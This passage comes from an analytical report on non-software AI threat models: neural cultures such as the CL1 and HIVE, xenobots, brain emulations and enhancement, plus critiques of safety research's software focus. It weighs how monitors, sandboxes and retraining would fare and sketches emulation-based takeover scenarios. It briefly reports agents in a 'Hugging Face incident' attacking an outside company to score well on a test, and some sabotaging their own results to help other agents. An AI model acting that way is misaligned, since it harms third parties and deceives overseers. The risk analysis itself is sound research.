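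Resistance can also be dangerous. Jedlička proposes the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect extremely powerful AI, whether or not it arrives. On this account, a violent struggle over AI could do more damage than the AI systems themselves. The critique therefore gives good reason to doubt that disempowerment would be smooth and universal, but much less reason to expect a good outcome.

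The more hopeful objection is that slow harms leave time to correct them. After scientists discovered that certain chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, for example, countries agreed to phase them out. Action on climate change has been much slower, although the danger is just as well known, because fossil fuels are more valuable and harder to replace. Automated labour would probably also be valuable and hard to replace.

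Gradual disempowerment also reduces people's ability to reverse it while they are deciding whether to act. Suppose the public's ability to force a change falls by 10% a year. After seven years, the public would have nearly half of its original power (0.9^7), and after 20 years, about an eighth (0.9^20). Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to help suppress a revolt, and police robots would make that easier.

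These numbers are invented, and the decline might be slower or not happen at all. The public could even gain power for a while if AI advisers helped ordinary people understand policies and organise. But a society can't rely on correcting the problem once it becomes obvious. It would need to protect some forms of human control early, such as through a law requiring human approval of certain government decisions. Most voters may see little reason to support such protections at that stage.

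## Computers made of living neurons

Robots, agent networks and automated firms nearly all depend on programs that run on silicon chips. A neural culture replaces part of the program with living neurons, grown in a dish or on a chip and connected to a computer. The tissue might become capable enough to be dangerous, or it might defeat safeguards designed for agents that are stored as files. The evidence for the second possibility is much stronger so far, although today's cultures can do so little that there is hardly any harm for the safeguards to prevent.

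### How a culture plays a game

The neurons in Cortical Labs' computers start as skin or blood cells from adult donors, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*. Scientists turn these into stem cells, which can become many types of cell, and then into neurons. The young neurons settle on a chip with about 60 electrodes and form their own connections. They take about 90 days to mature, and a life-support system feeds them and removes their waste.

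The electrodes can deliver small pulses of current to the neurons and detect the brief electrical signals, or spikes, that the neurons produce. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, describe how a computer uses them to turn an observation into an action:

action = decode(culture(encode(observation)))

In their experiment, a culture steered a figure towards food on a grid of 36 squares. Its only input was the direction in which the smell of food was strongest, which a conventional program encoded as the rate of pulses sent to one area of the chip. With one successful setting, 4 pulses a second meant left, 22 meant straight ahead, and 40 meant right or behind. The program then counted spikes in three other areas, which stood for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The figure made the move whose area showed the largest rise in activity above its usual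 level.

The culture then received regular bursts of pulses as feedback for a good move and random pulses for a bad one. Hon Weng Chong, who founded Cortical Labs, told Frazis (2026) in an interview in *Living computers* that neurons seem to adapt in ways that make their input more predictable, so order can work as a reward and noise as a punishment. Chong accepts that this theory is incomplete, since an animal that cared only about reducing surprise would never leave a dark, quiet room.

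The rules for encoding and decoding stay fixed while the culture plays. If its play improves, the change must have happened in the cells.

### From Pong to a product

Cortical Labs became known for a 2022 study in which about 800,000 neurons learned to play the video game Pong. The neurons learned within minutes, according to Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*. The company then combined the chip, the life-support system and a small conventional computer in a product called the CL1, which costs about $35,000, or $20,000 per unit in a rack. TechSpot reports that the first 115 units began shipping in 2025. People without a laboratory can rent access to cultures over the internet.

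In early 2026 a CL1 played the shooting game Doom, using code by the programmer Sean Cole. Ordinary software handled much of the task. An artificial neural network turned the picture on the screen into signals for the cells, and a standard learning algorithm ran alongside them. Scientific American reports that the combination played better than the algorithm alone. Chong told Frazis that the system stopped working when Cole removed the cells or replaced their spikes with fake ones. The neurons therefore contributed something, but these tests don't show how much.

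### Twelve settings out of 1,296

Whether a culture learns depends heavily on how the computer delivers its signals. Zhou and colleagues used a simple task with three possible observations and three possible moves, and varied six features of the signals, including the strength and rate of the pulses, in 1,296 combinations. They tested these on 26 cultures over about 4,000 hours, narrowing the list to 64 and then to 12 that consistently produced learning, fewer than one in 100 of the original combinations.

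With the best settings, the culture's move matched the direction of the smell 39% of the time in the first round and 53% in the fifth. Guessing would give 33%. A chip with no cells stayed at around 10%. When the researchers reanalysed the recordings with the three areas of the chip swapped, the improvement disappeared on average.

The best of many noisy attempts will always look good, partly through luck. The same settings produced learning again in other cultures on other occasions, which is more convincing.

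The cultures also beat a deep Q-network (DQN), a standard program that learns by trial and error. When both had 150 moves, the cultures scored 18% higher in one long round and 25% higher over five short ones. The DQN needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. This supports the idea that living neurons learn from fewer examples, but the advantage is much smaller than the factor of up to 5,000 that Chong has claimed for some comparisons.

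The comparison favours the cultures when learning is measured by the number of moves instead of by time. With the best settings, the cultures took two to four seconds per move, then received feedback for twice as long. A program can make thousands of moves per second in such a simple game. When Zhou and colleagues let the DQN play up to 1,000 rounds, it reached about 75% of the maximum score. Learning from few examples would be valuable for a robot in an unfamiliar building, where mistakes can have serious consequences. For most tasks, developers can give the program more practice instead.

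### Fifteen computers, a rack and a robot dog

A culture that performs well one day may do worse the next. WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026) reports that Cortical Labs built its HIVE system, which connects 15 CL1s, partly to deal with this. The company presented HIVE at a conference in Washington in October 2026.

*Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a deep Q-network scored about 32% of the maximum at steering a character around a grid, while the best single CL1 scored 40%. Several CL1s choosing moves together scored about 70%, and groups of CL1s that each handled part of the task scored about 80%. In a separate test, connecting seven units raised accuracy at recognising symbols from about 80% to 99%.

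Much of the gain in the symbol test could come from simple voting. If seven units each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. With several symbols to choose from, wrong votes would also tend to be spread across different symbols, making the correct one even more likely to win. Cortical Labs says that the cultures began dividing up tasks without being taught to, which would be more interesting than voting. But the best navigation score came when the researchers divided the work themselves.

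The DQN's low score doesn't show that HIVE has surpassed conventional AI either. A DQN is a simple program by current standards, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment it did much better with more training.

The other large system is a rack of 20 CL1s in Singapore, which the National University of Singapore's medical school, the data centre operator DayOne and Cortical Labs unveiled on 6 August 2026. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) reports that a full rack draws 800 to 1,000 watts, while a dense rack of AI chips can draw more than 100,000 watts. These figures don't show that the CL1 rack is more efficient, because efficiency depends on energy per unit of work. *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (IO+, 2026) points out that nobody has published benchmarks that would allow that comparison.

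Lab-grown neurons have started to control physical machines as well. McRae (2026), in *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs*, also reports up to 83% accuracy at reading Braille characters by combining organoids, small three-dimensional clumps of brain tissue. Guiding a robot dog needn't be much harder than steering a dot on a grid, though it sounds more alarming. A culture that can signal "forward", "left" and "right" could direct the dog while ordinary software controls its walking.

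### The price of 86 billion neurons

The Singapore rack probably contains about 4 million neurons, or 200,000 per CL1. Zhou and colleagues, most of whom work for Cortical Labs, put 200,000 neurons on each chip in their mixed cultures, and Chong says that this number is now typical. IO+ reports 800,000 per CL1, which would mean 16 million in the rack. That figure may come from the Pong experiment, which used about 800,000 neurons.

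A human brain has about 86 billion. To match that number with CL1s, someone would need

86,000,000,000 / 200,000 = 430,000 units

At $35,000 each, 430,000 units would cost about $15 billion, or $8.6 billion at the rack price. A large technology company could afford this, although Cortical Labs' first commercial batch was only 115 units. Cortical Labs says the cells last up to six months, so the owner would have to replace all 430,000 cultures about twice a year.

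Zhou and colleagues measured the power use of 67 CL1s and found a median of about 23 watts. At that rate, 430,000 would draw roughly 10 megawatts, about half a million times as much as a human brain, which runs on about 20 watts. The neurons themselves may be very efficient, but the equipment that keeps them alive and communicates with them greatly increases the system's total power use.

### Why the number of neurons isn't enough

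There is no particular reason to expect even this enormous machine to think like a person, because the number of neurons alone doesn't determine what a brain or culture can do. Elephants have more neurons than people do. A fruit fly has about 140,000, fewer than a typical CL1, and can fly, find a mate and dodge a hand, while a culture with more neurons needs a carefully tuned interface to choose among three moves.

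Chong thinks the difference is largely structural. Neurons in a brain form layers, columns and specialised regions, whereas a CL1 culture is closer to a flat sheet. Evolution shaped the fly's wiring for its body and surroundings. Nobody has designed equivalent wiring for a culture, and neuroscientists don't understand the brain well enough to specify it. Cortical Labs has found that guiding neurons through tiny channels gives it more control over the network, but this is very far from reproducing a brain region.

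Communication between units would also be a problem, because each CL1 has about 60 electrodes for 200,000 neurons, or one for every 3,300 or so. Neurons in a brain connect directly to thousands of others, but most of the activity in one CL1 would never reach the next. A collection of 430,000 units would therefore be more like 430,000 small brains exchanging limited information than one large brain.

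The machine would also need training. Children learn for years through their bodies and from other people, while the cultures in the navigation experiment learned from a signal with three possible values. More complicated signals would give researchers more settings to search. If they doubled the number of signal features from six to 12, with similar choices for each, the 1,296 combinations would become about 1.7 million (1,296²). Researchers could use better search methods to avoid trying them all, but each trial would still run at the speed of living cells.

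Larger organoids and better connections could ease some of these limits, but researchers would still face a difficult scientific problem that spending $15 billion on existing units wouldn't solve.

### Easy to contain, hard to inspect

Neural cultures do poorly on the first two of the five tests for a central threat model. People have already built them, but a culture with dangerous general abilities doesn't look likely soon. The worst harm a present culture could do depends almost entirely on what somebody connects it to. If one steered a heavy robot into a crowd, the danger would come from the robot, and a faulty conventional controller could cause the same accident.

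Bostrom's early paper raised only the possibility that a superintelligence might consist of cultured cortical tissue. Zhou and colleagues don't argue that neural cultures pose a catastrophic risk. An argument that they do would have to rely on general accounts of how a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and the experiments so far don't show how neural cultures could be developed into one.

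The same facts about tissue can help or hurt on the third and fourth tests, whether people can reverse the harm and whether existing safeguards work. Tissue can't be copied digitally, which keeps it from spreading as a dangerous program could but also keeps engineers from testing it safely on a copy.

| Property of the tissue | Effect on a dangerous agent | Effect on oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Takes about three months to mature | Can't multiply quickly | Repeating a test with new cells is slow |
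| Dies within about six months | Needs people to replace its cells | Evidence of what went wrong dies too |
| Nobody can copy what it has learned | Can't spread to other computers | Nobody can test identical copies |
| Has no backup | Can't return after its cells die | Nobody can restore an earlier, safer version |
| Nobody can read it like a file | Little direct effect | Inspectors see activity at only about 60 points |
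| Learns while it works | Can adapt to new situations | Test results may soon be out of date |

The items in the last two rows would cause a safety team the most trouble. Developers can test a fixed version of a conventional AI model, but Chong describes a culture as having no separate training phase, because it learns and acts in the same loop. A culture might change after passing a test, and nobody could restore the tested version to find out why. Laboratories can store young cells, and engineers can reuse the best signal settings with new cultures, but neither preserves what a particular culture has learned.

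For now, a culture's limitations matter more than the difficulty of overseeing it. It can't escape over the internet, and it dies if people stop supplying nutrients. It interacts with the world only through electrodes and conventional software, so engineers can restrict what it does even if they can't tell how it decides. A sandbox should work very well, since a culture senses only what a computer sends it.

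Groups of cultures would weaken one of these protections. If a culture in HIVE stops responding, the others keep working. Engineers might eventually replace cultures one by one and let the new ones learn from the old, so that the system outlives all its original cells. That would still require years of cooperation from people with specialised equipment.

Hybrid systems are a more immediate concern. One early user connected a culture to a language model so that the neurons' activity influenced its choice of words, and another connected a culture to a trading system. In both cases, most of the danger would come from the software and its access to the outside world. But the neurons make a familiar system harder to test, because nobody can copy, freeze or restore them. A company using such a hybrid for anything important would need firm limits on its outputs, enforced by software that doesn't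 depend on the tissue.

On the fifth test, today's cultures would pose hardly any danger if software superintelligence were made safe, because they pose hardly any now. A future culture with human-level abilities could still be misaligned, and methods that adjust a neural network's stored numbers wouldn't work on it. But to be a threat, it would have to arrive before safe software could help people prevent or contain it, and software is far ahead.

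### Xenobots and the definition of an agent

Xenobots, tiny clusters of frog cells that assemble themselves into moving bodies, can't learn as neural cultures do, but they can reproduce, which neural cultures can't. In 2021, Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that xenobots moving through a dish of loose frog cells pushed some of the cells into piles. Some of the piles developed into new xenobots, which could do the same. A computer search found a body shape that kept this going for more generations, but the process still died out after a few, and it depended on the researchers providing loose cells.

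These xenobots don't count as artificial agents in the sense that matters for misalignment, even though "self-replicating living robot" sounds extremely dangerous. They were constructed and they acted, but they didn't choose among actions in pursuit of an outcome. They had no neurons, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they chose to make copies. The piles resulted from how their bodies moved, much as a snowplough leaves banks of snow at the side of the road.

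If someone made a living artefact that could reproduce in the wild, it could do serious damage without any intelligence, as viruses and invasive species do. The right precautions would come from biosafety, such as physical containment and limits on what the artefact can survive on, and studying its goals would be a waste of time. Software can combine learning with rapid copying, which neither xenobots nor neural cultures do.

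### Could a culture suffer?

The possibility that a culture has experiences is a concern even if the culture could never hurt anyone. The title of the Pong paper, which appears on Cortical Labs' *Our Research*, says that the neurons "exhibit sentience". Chong favours a definition from a 2022 paper, under which sentience means the ability to respond to stimuli. By that standard, a single-celled organism that swims away from a disturbance is sentient. Most people who worry about sentience are instead asking whether the culture has any subjective experience and whether it can suffer.

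Chong doesn't believe that 200,000 neurons without a brain's structure are conscious. He mentions blindsight, in which people who report seeing nothing can still avoid obstacles or catch a ball. This is a good reason not to treat skill at Pong or Doom as evidence of experience. Poor performance is also weak evidence against experience, because performance and experience don't always occur together.

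The strongest reason to take seriously the possibility that neuron cultures could be conscious is that human neurons support consciousness in human brains, whereas it is an open question whether the silicon that runs a computer program can support it at all. Neurons alone are clearly not sufficient, since much of the activity in a living brain happens without awareness. But the changes that would make cultures more capable, such as more structure and better connections between regions, would also make them more like the brains that are known to be conscious, so researchers can't easily make cultures more capable without risking making them conscious.

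Sentience would also complicate containment. Cutting off a dangerous culture's nutrients is an effective way to stop it, but might be cruel if the culture can suffer. Sentience would also raise doubts about using random pulses as punishment, and about a business that replaces its cells every six months. A machine with 430,000 cultures would repeat any such wrong hundreds of thousands of times.

None of this shows that a CL1 suffers, and a flat sheet of neurons that struggles to tell left from right is a weak candidate for suffering. It would still be sensible to agree on which signs would justify stopping an experiment before anyone builds much larger or more brain-like cultures. Cortical Labs has at least recognised the question, as its publications include a paper on using such systems to investigate "morally relevant states". But the company also sells the cultures, and the people who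 decide when to stop an experiment shouldn't depend on those sales.

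## Brain emulations and enhanced human minds

Unlike a neural culture, a brain emulation would be ordinary software. It would start with one person's memories, habits and values, whereas developers train today's language models on vast amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour.

### Scanning, inferring and running

Scientists would first scan the brain's structure. Bostrom, writing in The Conversation, describes freezing a brain or turning it into a glass-like solid, cutting it into thin slices and passing them under an array of microscopes. Software would then trace each neuron from slice to slice and produce a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons.

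Scientists would next have to infer how each part behaves. A connectome shows that two neurons meet, but not how strongly one affects the other or how experience changes the connection. Recordings from living brains can supply some of this information, and scientists would have to estimate the rest from the shape and chemistry of the cells.

The last step is to run the model and connect it to a real or simulated body. In a common simple version, each artificial neuron adds up the signals it receives, gradually leaks charge and fires when the total passes a threshold. More detailed versions also track the currents in different parts of each cell, which takes much more computing power.

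*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. This matters for safety because the same problem applies to values. The model might express the writer's principles and still act differently from the writer in a tempting situation that the diary never describes.

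### From 300 neurons to 86 billion

Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons. They say nobody has yet recorded that share of any animal's neurons at once.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Most recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | All, in several worms | About half | Simple movement in a virtual body |
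| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All | Much of the brain, but not every cell separately | Whole brain, with simplified neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Part of one cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million | Pieces of cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | A small part of one cubic millimetre | About 100 with one probe | Human-sized networks with estimated wiring |

The worm C. elegans is an example of how much a connectome, or map of neural connections, leaves out. Scientists published the worm's wiring in 1986, after 15 years of work, but still can't emulate the worm. When researchers stimulated individual neurons and watched the others respond, the signals often didn't follow the routes expected from the map, because the neurons also communicate through chemicals released outside their connections. Up to half of the connections can also differ between two worms of the same age.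 One of the best recent models, BAAIWorm, simulates 136 neurons and reproduces the zigzag path a worm takes towards an attractive chemical.

Results for the fly are more encouraging. In 2024 a team led by Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 survey, built a working model from the fly's connectome, using simple neurons and adjusting only one number, the overall strength of the connections. The model's predictions matched 91% of 164 experimental results, mostly about feeding and grooming. Wiring alone therefore carries a lot of information about what a brain does. But every neuron in the model is inactive until something stimulates it, and the model can't learn.

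The approach gets much harder with a mouse. Scientists can image dead tissue slowly, but they have to record a living brain's activity as it happens, and light scatters too much to show individual cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Zanichelli and colleagues see no foreseeable way to record all of a mouse's neurons at once. Researchers would instead have to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably.

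Cost is another obstacle. Mapping a neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion, though mammalian neurons are larger and more complicated. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron that software had traced. At that rate, checking 86 billion neurons would take about 150 million people working for a year. Better AI has since cut the main tracing errors by a factor of ten or more, so the time needed could fall quickly.

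Computers can already run networks as large as a human brain, including one with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion connections. But since nobody has a detailed map of a human brain, such projects mainly test the computers and don't reproduce any particular person's brain.

### The fly that Eon said it had uploaded

In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to clean its antennae and began to eat. The Decoder reported Eon's claim in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, and Eon's chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

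Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more modest system. The team, which included Shiu, connected his brain model to an existing virtual body. When the fly touches sugar or gathers virtual dust, the program activates the matching sensory neurons. It then runs the brain model for 15 milliseconds and reads a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Those signals make the body go forward, turn, groom or feed. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the cycle repeats.

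A separate controller, not the brain model, works out how to move the six legs. It was trained to imitate real flies. Eon Systems compares the command neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, and admits that it chose some of the links between brain and body by hand. Activity in the simulated fly's visual system had little effect on its behaviour. The model also lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

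Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* objects that such a capable body can hide a brain model's failures. Even random signals could produce what looks like fly behaviour if each one triggered realistic walking or grooming. One check would be to replace the brain model with a short script that makes the fly groom when it is dusty, feed when it touches sugar and otherwise walk. If the resulting video looked much the same, the original video would be poor evidence that the brain model was doing anything flylike.

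The Carboncopies Foundation wants emulation researchers to show that the model's internal activity matches a living fly's, including when the fly isn't performing a task. A model of one particular fly should also have that fly's memories. By this standard, Shiu's original experiments were better evidence than the video, because they compared the model's predictions with what happened when researchers activated or silenced neurons in real flies.

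The same mistake would be much more serious with a human emulation. Engineers might connect a poor brain model to a language model that supplied fluent speech, and the result could sound like the donor while sharing few of the donor's values. To trust it, people would need evidence about how it reached decisions, especially in situations the donor never faced.

### Would a copied person be safe?

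Many people worried about AI would welcome an accurate emulation. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, Byrnes (2023) explains that they have traditionally wanted emulation to arrive before artificial general intelligence, partly because people would roughly know what they were getting, but have thought this unrealistic. Emulated researchers could also work on AI safety at high speed. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon suggests that emulation might help people build safe AI, but does not present it as a stable end state.

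Human values include ambition, cruelty and loyalty to bad causes, and they change with experience. An emulation running at 100 times human speed would live through a century in a year, perhaps with only its own copies for company, and nobody knows what that would do to a person. Even a kind and sensible donor would be reassuring only if the copies stayed kind and sensible and their owners did not interfere with them.

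*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) argues that owners would have strong reasons to copy, modify and delete brain emulations. A company could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. The company could also try different kinds of teaching, or the digital equivalent of drugs and brain surgery, on thousands of copies, then keep the best result as the template for the next generation and delete the rest.

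Most people would object to being deleted, so the method favours emulations that don't mind. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Some people might already accept being deleted. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. A company would need only one suitable donor, because it could make as many copies as it could run.

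Competition could turn a small minority of willing emulations into nearly the whole population. If they start at 1% of the population, and the ratio of their numbers to everyone else's grows by 20% with each round of investment, they would make up about half the population after 25 rounds and 99% after 50. The 20% is invented, but Shulman expects wages to fall until they barely cover the cost of hardware, so even a modest advantage could leave other emulations unable to pay for the hardware they run on.

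The same methods could produce loyal soldiers and police. A government could test one emulation exhaustively, copy it millions of times and keep replacing the copies before their views drifted. Shulman imagines one such officer for every other resident, which could make a dictatorship permanent. A superorganism might also fear war less, because if retaliation destroyed 90% of its members, it could replace them from saved copies.

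Shulman also suggests that emulations could make it possible to enforce a treaty against dangerous technology, including reckless experiments on emulations. Rival states could send joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies that each side trusted, into each other's laboratories. Resetting the inspectors to an earlier saved state would erase any secrets they had learned.

The economic part of this argument has weakened since 2010, because trained AI already fills much of the role that Shulman expected emulations to play. Companies routinely copy and delete AI agents, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident agreed to ruin their own results to help the others. Emulations would have to compete with such systems for work. The political part has weakened less, since a ruler might trust copies of himself more than AI trained by a laboratory.

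### When emulation research only partly succeeds

Bostrom expected emulation research to produce neuromorphic (brain-inspired) AI first, then distorted, "human-ish" minds, before any faithful copy. He disliked the neuromorphic route because programmers could borrow the brain's methods without understanding them. This objection is weaker now than it was in 2014, because developers don't fully understand the AI systems they already train.

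Some opponents of emulation research go further and argue that it is harmful unless it succeeds completely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An emulation needs many parts to work together, including learning, memory and the drives behind kindness and restraint.
2. Researchers will understand some of these parts long before they understand all of them.
3. Any part that makes brains intelligent would be useful to AI companies, which are better placed than neuroscientists to exploit it.
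4. A partial copy can be capable without being humane, especially if researchers fill the gaps with machine learning.
5. The research is therefore likely to speed up dangerous AI before it produces a trustworthy emulation, and may never produce one.

Secrecy would be an unreliable defence, because a project this large would need many people and years of work. The opponents allow some exceptions. For example, if someone else had already worked out the brain's learning methods, anything an emulation project revealed would add less danger.

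The best reply is to judge each kind of research separately. Byrnes argues that better connectomes would reveal more about the brain's systems of reward and motivation than about how it learns, and so would help alignment more than capabilities. The cortex, which does much of the learning, seems to use similar circuits throughout, so small samples may already show most of what a full map would. The circuits behind drives such as hunger and loneliness are more varied and lie deeper in the brain. Marblestone and Payne similarly point out in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that today's cubic-millimetre samples of cortex leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour.

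This is a good defence of mapping, but not of a project that aims at complete emulation, which would also have to reproduce the learning. Byrnes also hopes that people reverse-engineer the cortex later rather than sooner. However, the opponents may overestimate how much the research would speed up AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and AI has advanced very quickly without their help.

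### Enhanced people

Genetically enhanced people would not be artificial agents in any useful sense. Parents and doctors might select an embryo's genes, but the child would grow up among other people, form its own goals and have the same rights and legal duties as anyone else. Treating such a person as a misaligned machine would be cruel and unhelpful. An unusually clever criminal or dictator could be very dangerous, but societies already have laws and institutions to deal with dangerous people.

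Brain-computer interfaces make the distinction between humans and artificial agents a little less clear. Neuralink's implant, for example, uses 1,024 electrodes to let paralysed people control a computer. Zanichelli and colleagues report a top speed of 8 bits per second, equivalent to choosing fewer than two random letters a second. This is very valuable to someone who can't use their hands, but it doesn't make anyone more intelligent. If a future implant let software steer its user's decisions, the artificial agent would be the software, with the user as its victim.

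Bostrom expected smarter computer scientists to hasten machine superintelligence, but he thought enhancement might still be the most attractive route because more competent people would then manage the transition. However, an enhanced child conceived in 2026 would be unlikely to start a research career before the late 2040s. Brain-computer interfaces could help sooner, and *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that fast interfaces might arrive long before emulations and help with alignment.

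### How emulations do on the five tests

Human brain emulation is very unlikely to arrive soon, because scientists have not yet mapped a whole mouse brain or emulated a worm. But the worst outcome would be as bad as almost anything in the software threat model, since a group of emulated people, copied and working at high speed, could do research, run an army or hold on to power indefinitely.

Harm from an emulation would be about as hard to reverse as harm from other software, because an emulation could copy itself to other machines. Backups would let engineers restore an earlier version, which they can't do with living tissue. But if emulations have experiences, shutting one down for good might amount to killing someone, so its owners might hesitate even when shutting it down was most urgent.

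Sandboxes and limits on access should work on an emulation, since it would sense and affect the world only through a computer. Other safeguards would work less well. An emulation wouldn't write out its reasoning for a monitor to read, and retraining methods designed for language models might damage a copied brain. Engineers could record the activity of every simulated neuron, but they would still have to work out what it meant.

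An emulated tyrant would still be dangerous even if trained AI were safe, but safe and highly capable AI would probably exist first and could help people detect or contain one. An emulation that greatly outperformed humans would by definition be a software superintelligence, though copied from a brain rather than trained. Planners could therefore address much of the danger by making sure that rules on copying, security and computing power cover emulations as well as trained AI.

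Emulations would deserve more attention if someone produced a worm or fly model that learned as the animal does and correctly predicted its responses to new situations over several days. A reliable way to infer how mammalian neurons behave from their structure would matter even more, because it would remove the main obstacle to progressing from a fly emulation to a mouse emulation. A treaty that strictly limited AI training but ignored brain models could also change whether emulations or advanced AI arrives first, because it would give companies and governments a reason to put far more than 500 people to work on emulation.

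## Whether the focus on software is a bias or a priority

Safety researchers could be right to concentrate on software even if they came to do so through habit or convenience. They could also have reasoned well ten years ago and failed to notice that the world had changed. Critics who call the focus a bias have different failings in mind, and researchers would redirect their work differently depending on which criticism they accepted.

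### Picturing intelligence as a creature

Drexler made the oldest complaint in 2019, that studies of superintelligence typically treat AI as the mind of a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision-makers. His essay *The Resource Frame*, revised in January 2026, calls this the "creature frame". He argues that people expect a powerful AI to be a single entity that has its own aims, protects itself and resists control, because evolution produced every intelligent being they had met before AI. Drexler would rather treat intelligence as a resource that people can divide up and direct.

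Drexler's argument rests on the difference between what evolution and training select for. Evolution selects whole organisms for survival and reproduction, so all of an animal's abilities developed to serve those ends. Training rewards a network for making fewer errors on its tasks, not for staying in existence. Drexler compares AI systems to domestic animals, which breeders selected for being useful and pleasing. On this view, the main worry is AI that becomes extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, at the expense of their judgement and independence.

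Drexler accepts that AI systems can pursue goals. Language models learn from text by people who seek power and want to stay alive, and can imitate them. He also accepts that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reasons to survive and gather resources, but only if it acts on that goal.

The essay is weakest on the burden of proof. Drexler says pessimists must show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some designs avoid this. That would settle whether the danger is inevitable, but a safety planner wants to know how likely somebody is to build the dangerous kind, and a safe design doesn't lower that probability until developers choose it. Drexler himself expected people to build general agents without a compelling reason. The agents in the Hugging Face incident weren't fighting for survival, but they attacked an outside company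 to do well on a test.

The charge also does little to support more work on robots or living neurons, because the alternative Drexler recommends is still mostly software. If anything, people more readily see a creature in a robot with a face and two arms than in a program.

### A bet on language models

The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) calls robots a "blind spot" and attributes this partly to the assumption that AI will do harm through computers or by persuading people. It cites a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini sent a man to a storage unit near Miami's airport to stage a "catastrophic accident" involving a truck. He gave up waiting for the truck and went home, but an AI with a body wouldn't have needed a person to stage the accident.

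The other assumption is that future AI will resemble today's language models in its design and training. Robot developers have little data, and their machines' mistakes are expensive, which could push them to invent systems that learn from few examples and keep learning while in use. If those methods turned out to be the route to general intelligence, the most powerful AI might be developed from robot models, and most safety research would have studied the wrong kind of system. The Institute calls this assumption "a bet the field is making without realizing it has made one" and describes work on robot models as the hedge.

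The focus on software is partly a bet that advanced AI will come from current methods, and many people knew they were making it. Many researchers interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) expected the first human-level AI to be something like GPT-4, only larger and with some additions. A smaller group thought it would take bigger breakthroughs. A year later, Shah and colleagues listed the continuation of current methods as the first of five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's approach. They thought these methods were the most plausible route to highly capable AI. They also gave the practical reason that planning safeguards requires some idea of how developers will build the system.

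They also described one way their assumptions could fail. If dangerous abilities came from combining many components that anyone could reproduce, safeguards on one component wouldn't keep the abilities away from criminals, who could rebuild that component without the safeguards.

The Institute's complaint would be fairer if it said that the field was open about betting on software but did little to prepare for being wrong. Shah and colleagues mention that a misaligned AI with a body might develop weapons and use them as threats, but conclude that this doesn't change their high-level approach. They may be right, but their conclusion needs evidence from robots.

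The bet on software has looked better since the middle of 2026. The Institute wrote that developers weren't using language models to control robots directly, because the models performed poorly. By November, general-purpose language models held the top two places in Playground's robot ranking. If that continues, household robots may well run on language models that safety researchers have already spent months testing.

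### Studying what is easy to study

A less flattering explanation is that researchers study language models because they are easier to study. Anyone with an internet connection and an ordinary graphics card can start testing one, while work on robot models usually requires a robot, a simulator and enough computing power for training.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay John Wentworth published in December 2024, explains how this could shape a whole field without anyone deciding it should. Wentworth imagines two new researchers. Alice picks a hard problem, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and leaves. Bob picks an easy one, has results to show after a few months, and keeps his funding. If this happens often enough, most of the field will be working on easy problems, whether or not they matter.

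The effect could be large. Suppose 100 people start work on language models and 100 on robots. Each year, 80% of the first group and 40% of the second get results good enough to continue. After three years, 51 people are still studying language models (100 × 0.8^3) and six are still studying robots (100 × 0.4^3). These numbers are invented, but they show how one subject could end up with eight times as many researchers as another that is equally important.

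Wentworth concedes that the easy problems might also be the right ones, so the selection story can't show that the focus is mistaken, only that its popularity is poor evidence in its favour. Some researchers also worry that the details of today's language models may be of little help with the composite AI systems of 2030, just as studying the transistors of the 1960s in great detail would have taught little about preventing modern hacking.

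Of the three critics, only the Institute wants more work on machines with bodies, so their complaints are not a shared objection to the focus on software. Wentworth thinks the field is avoiding the hardest problems of aligning superintelligence, and wants to recruit people with the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist to work on them. Drexler wants more attention to organised systems of AI services.

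### What defenders of the focus reply

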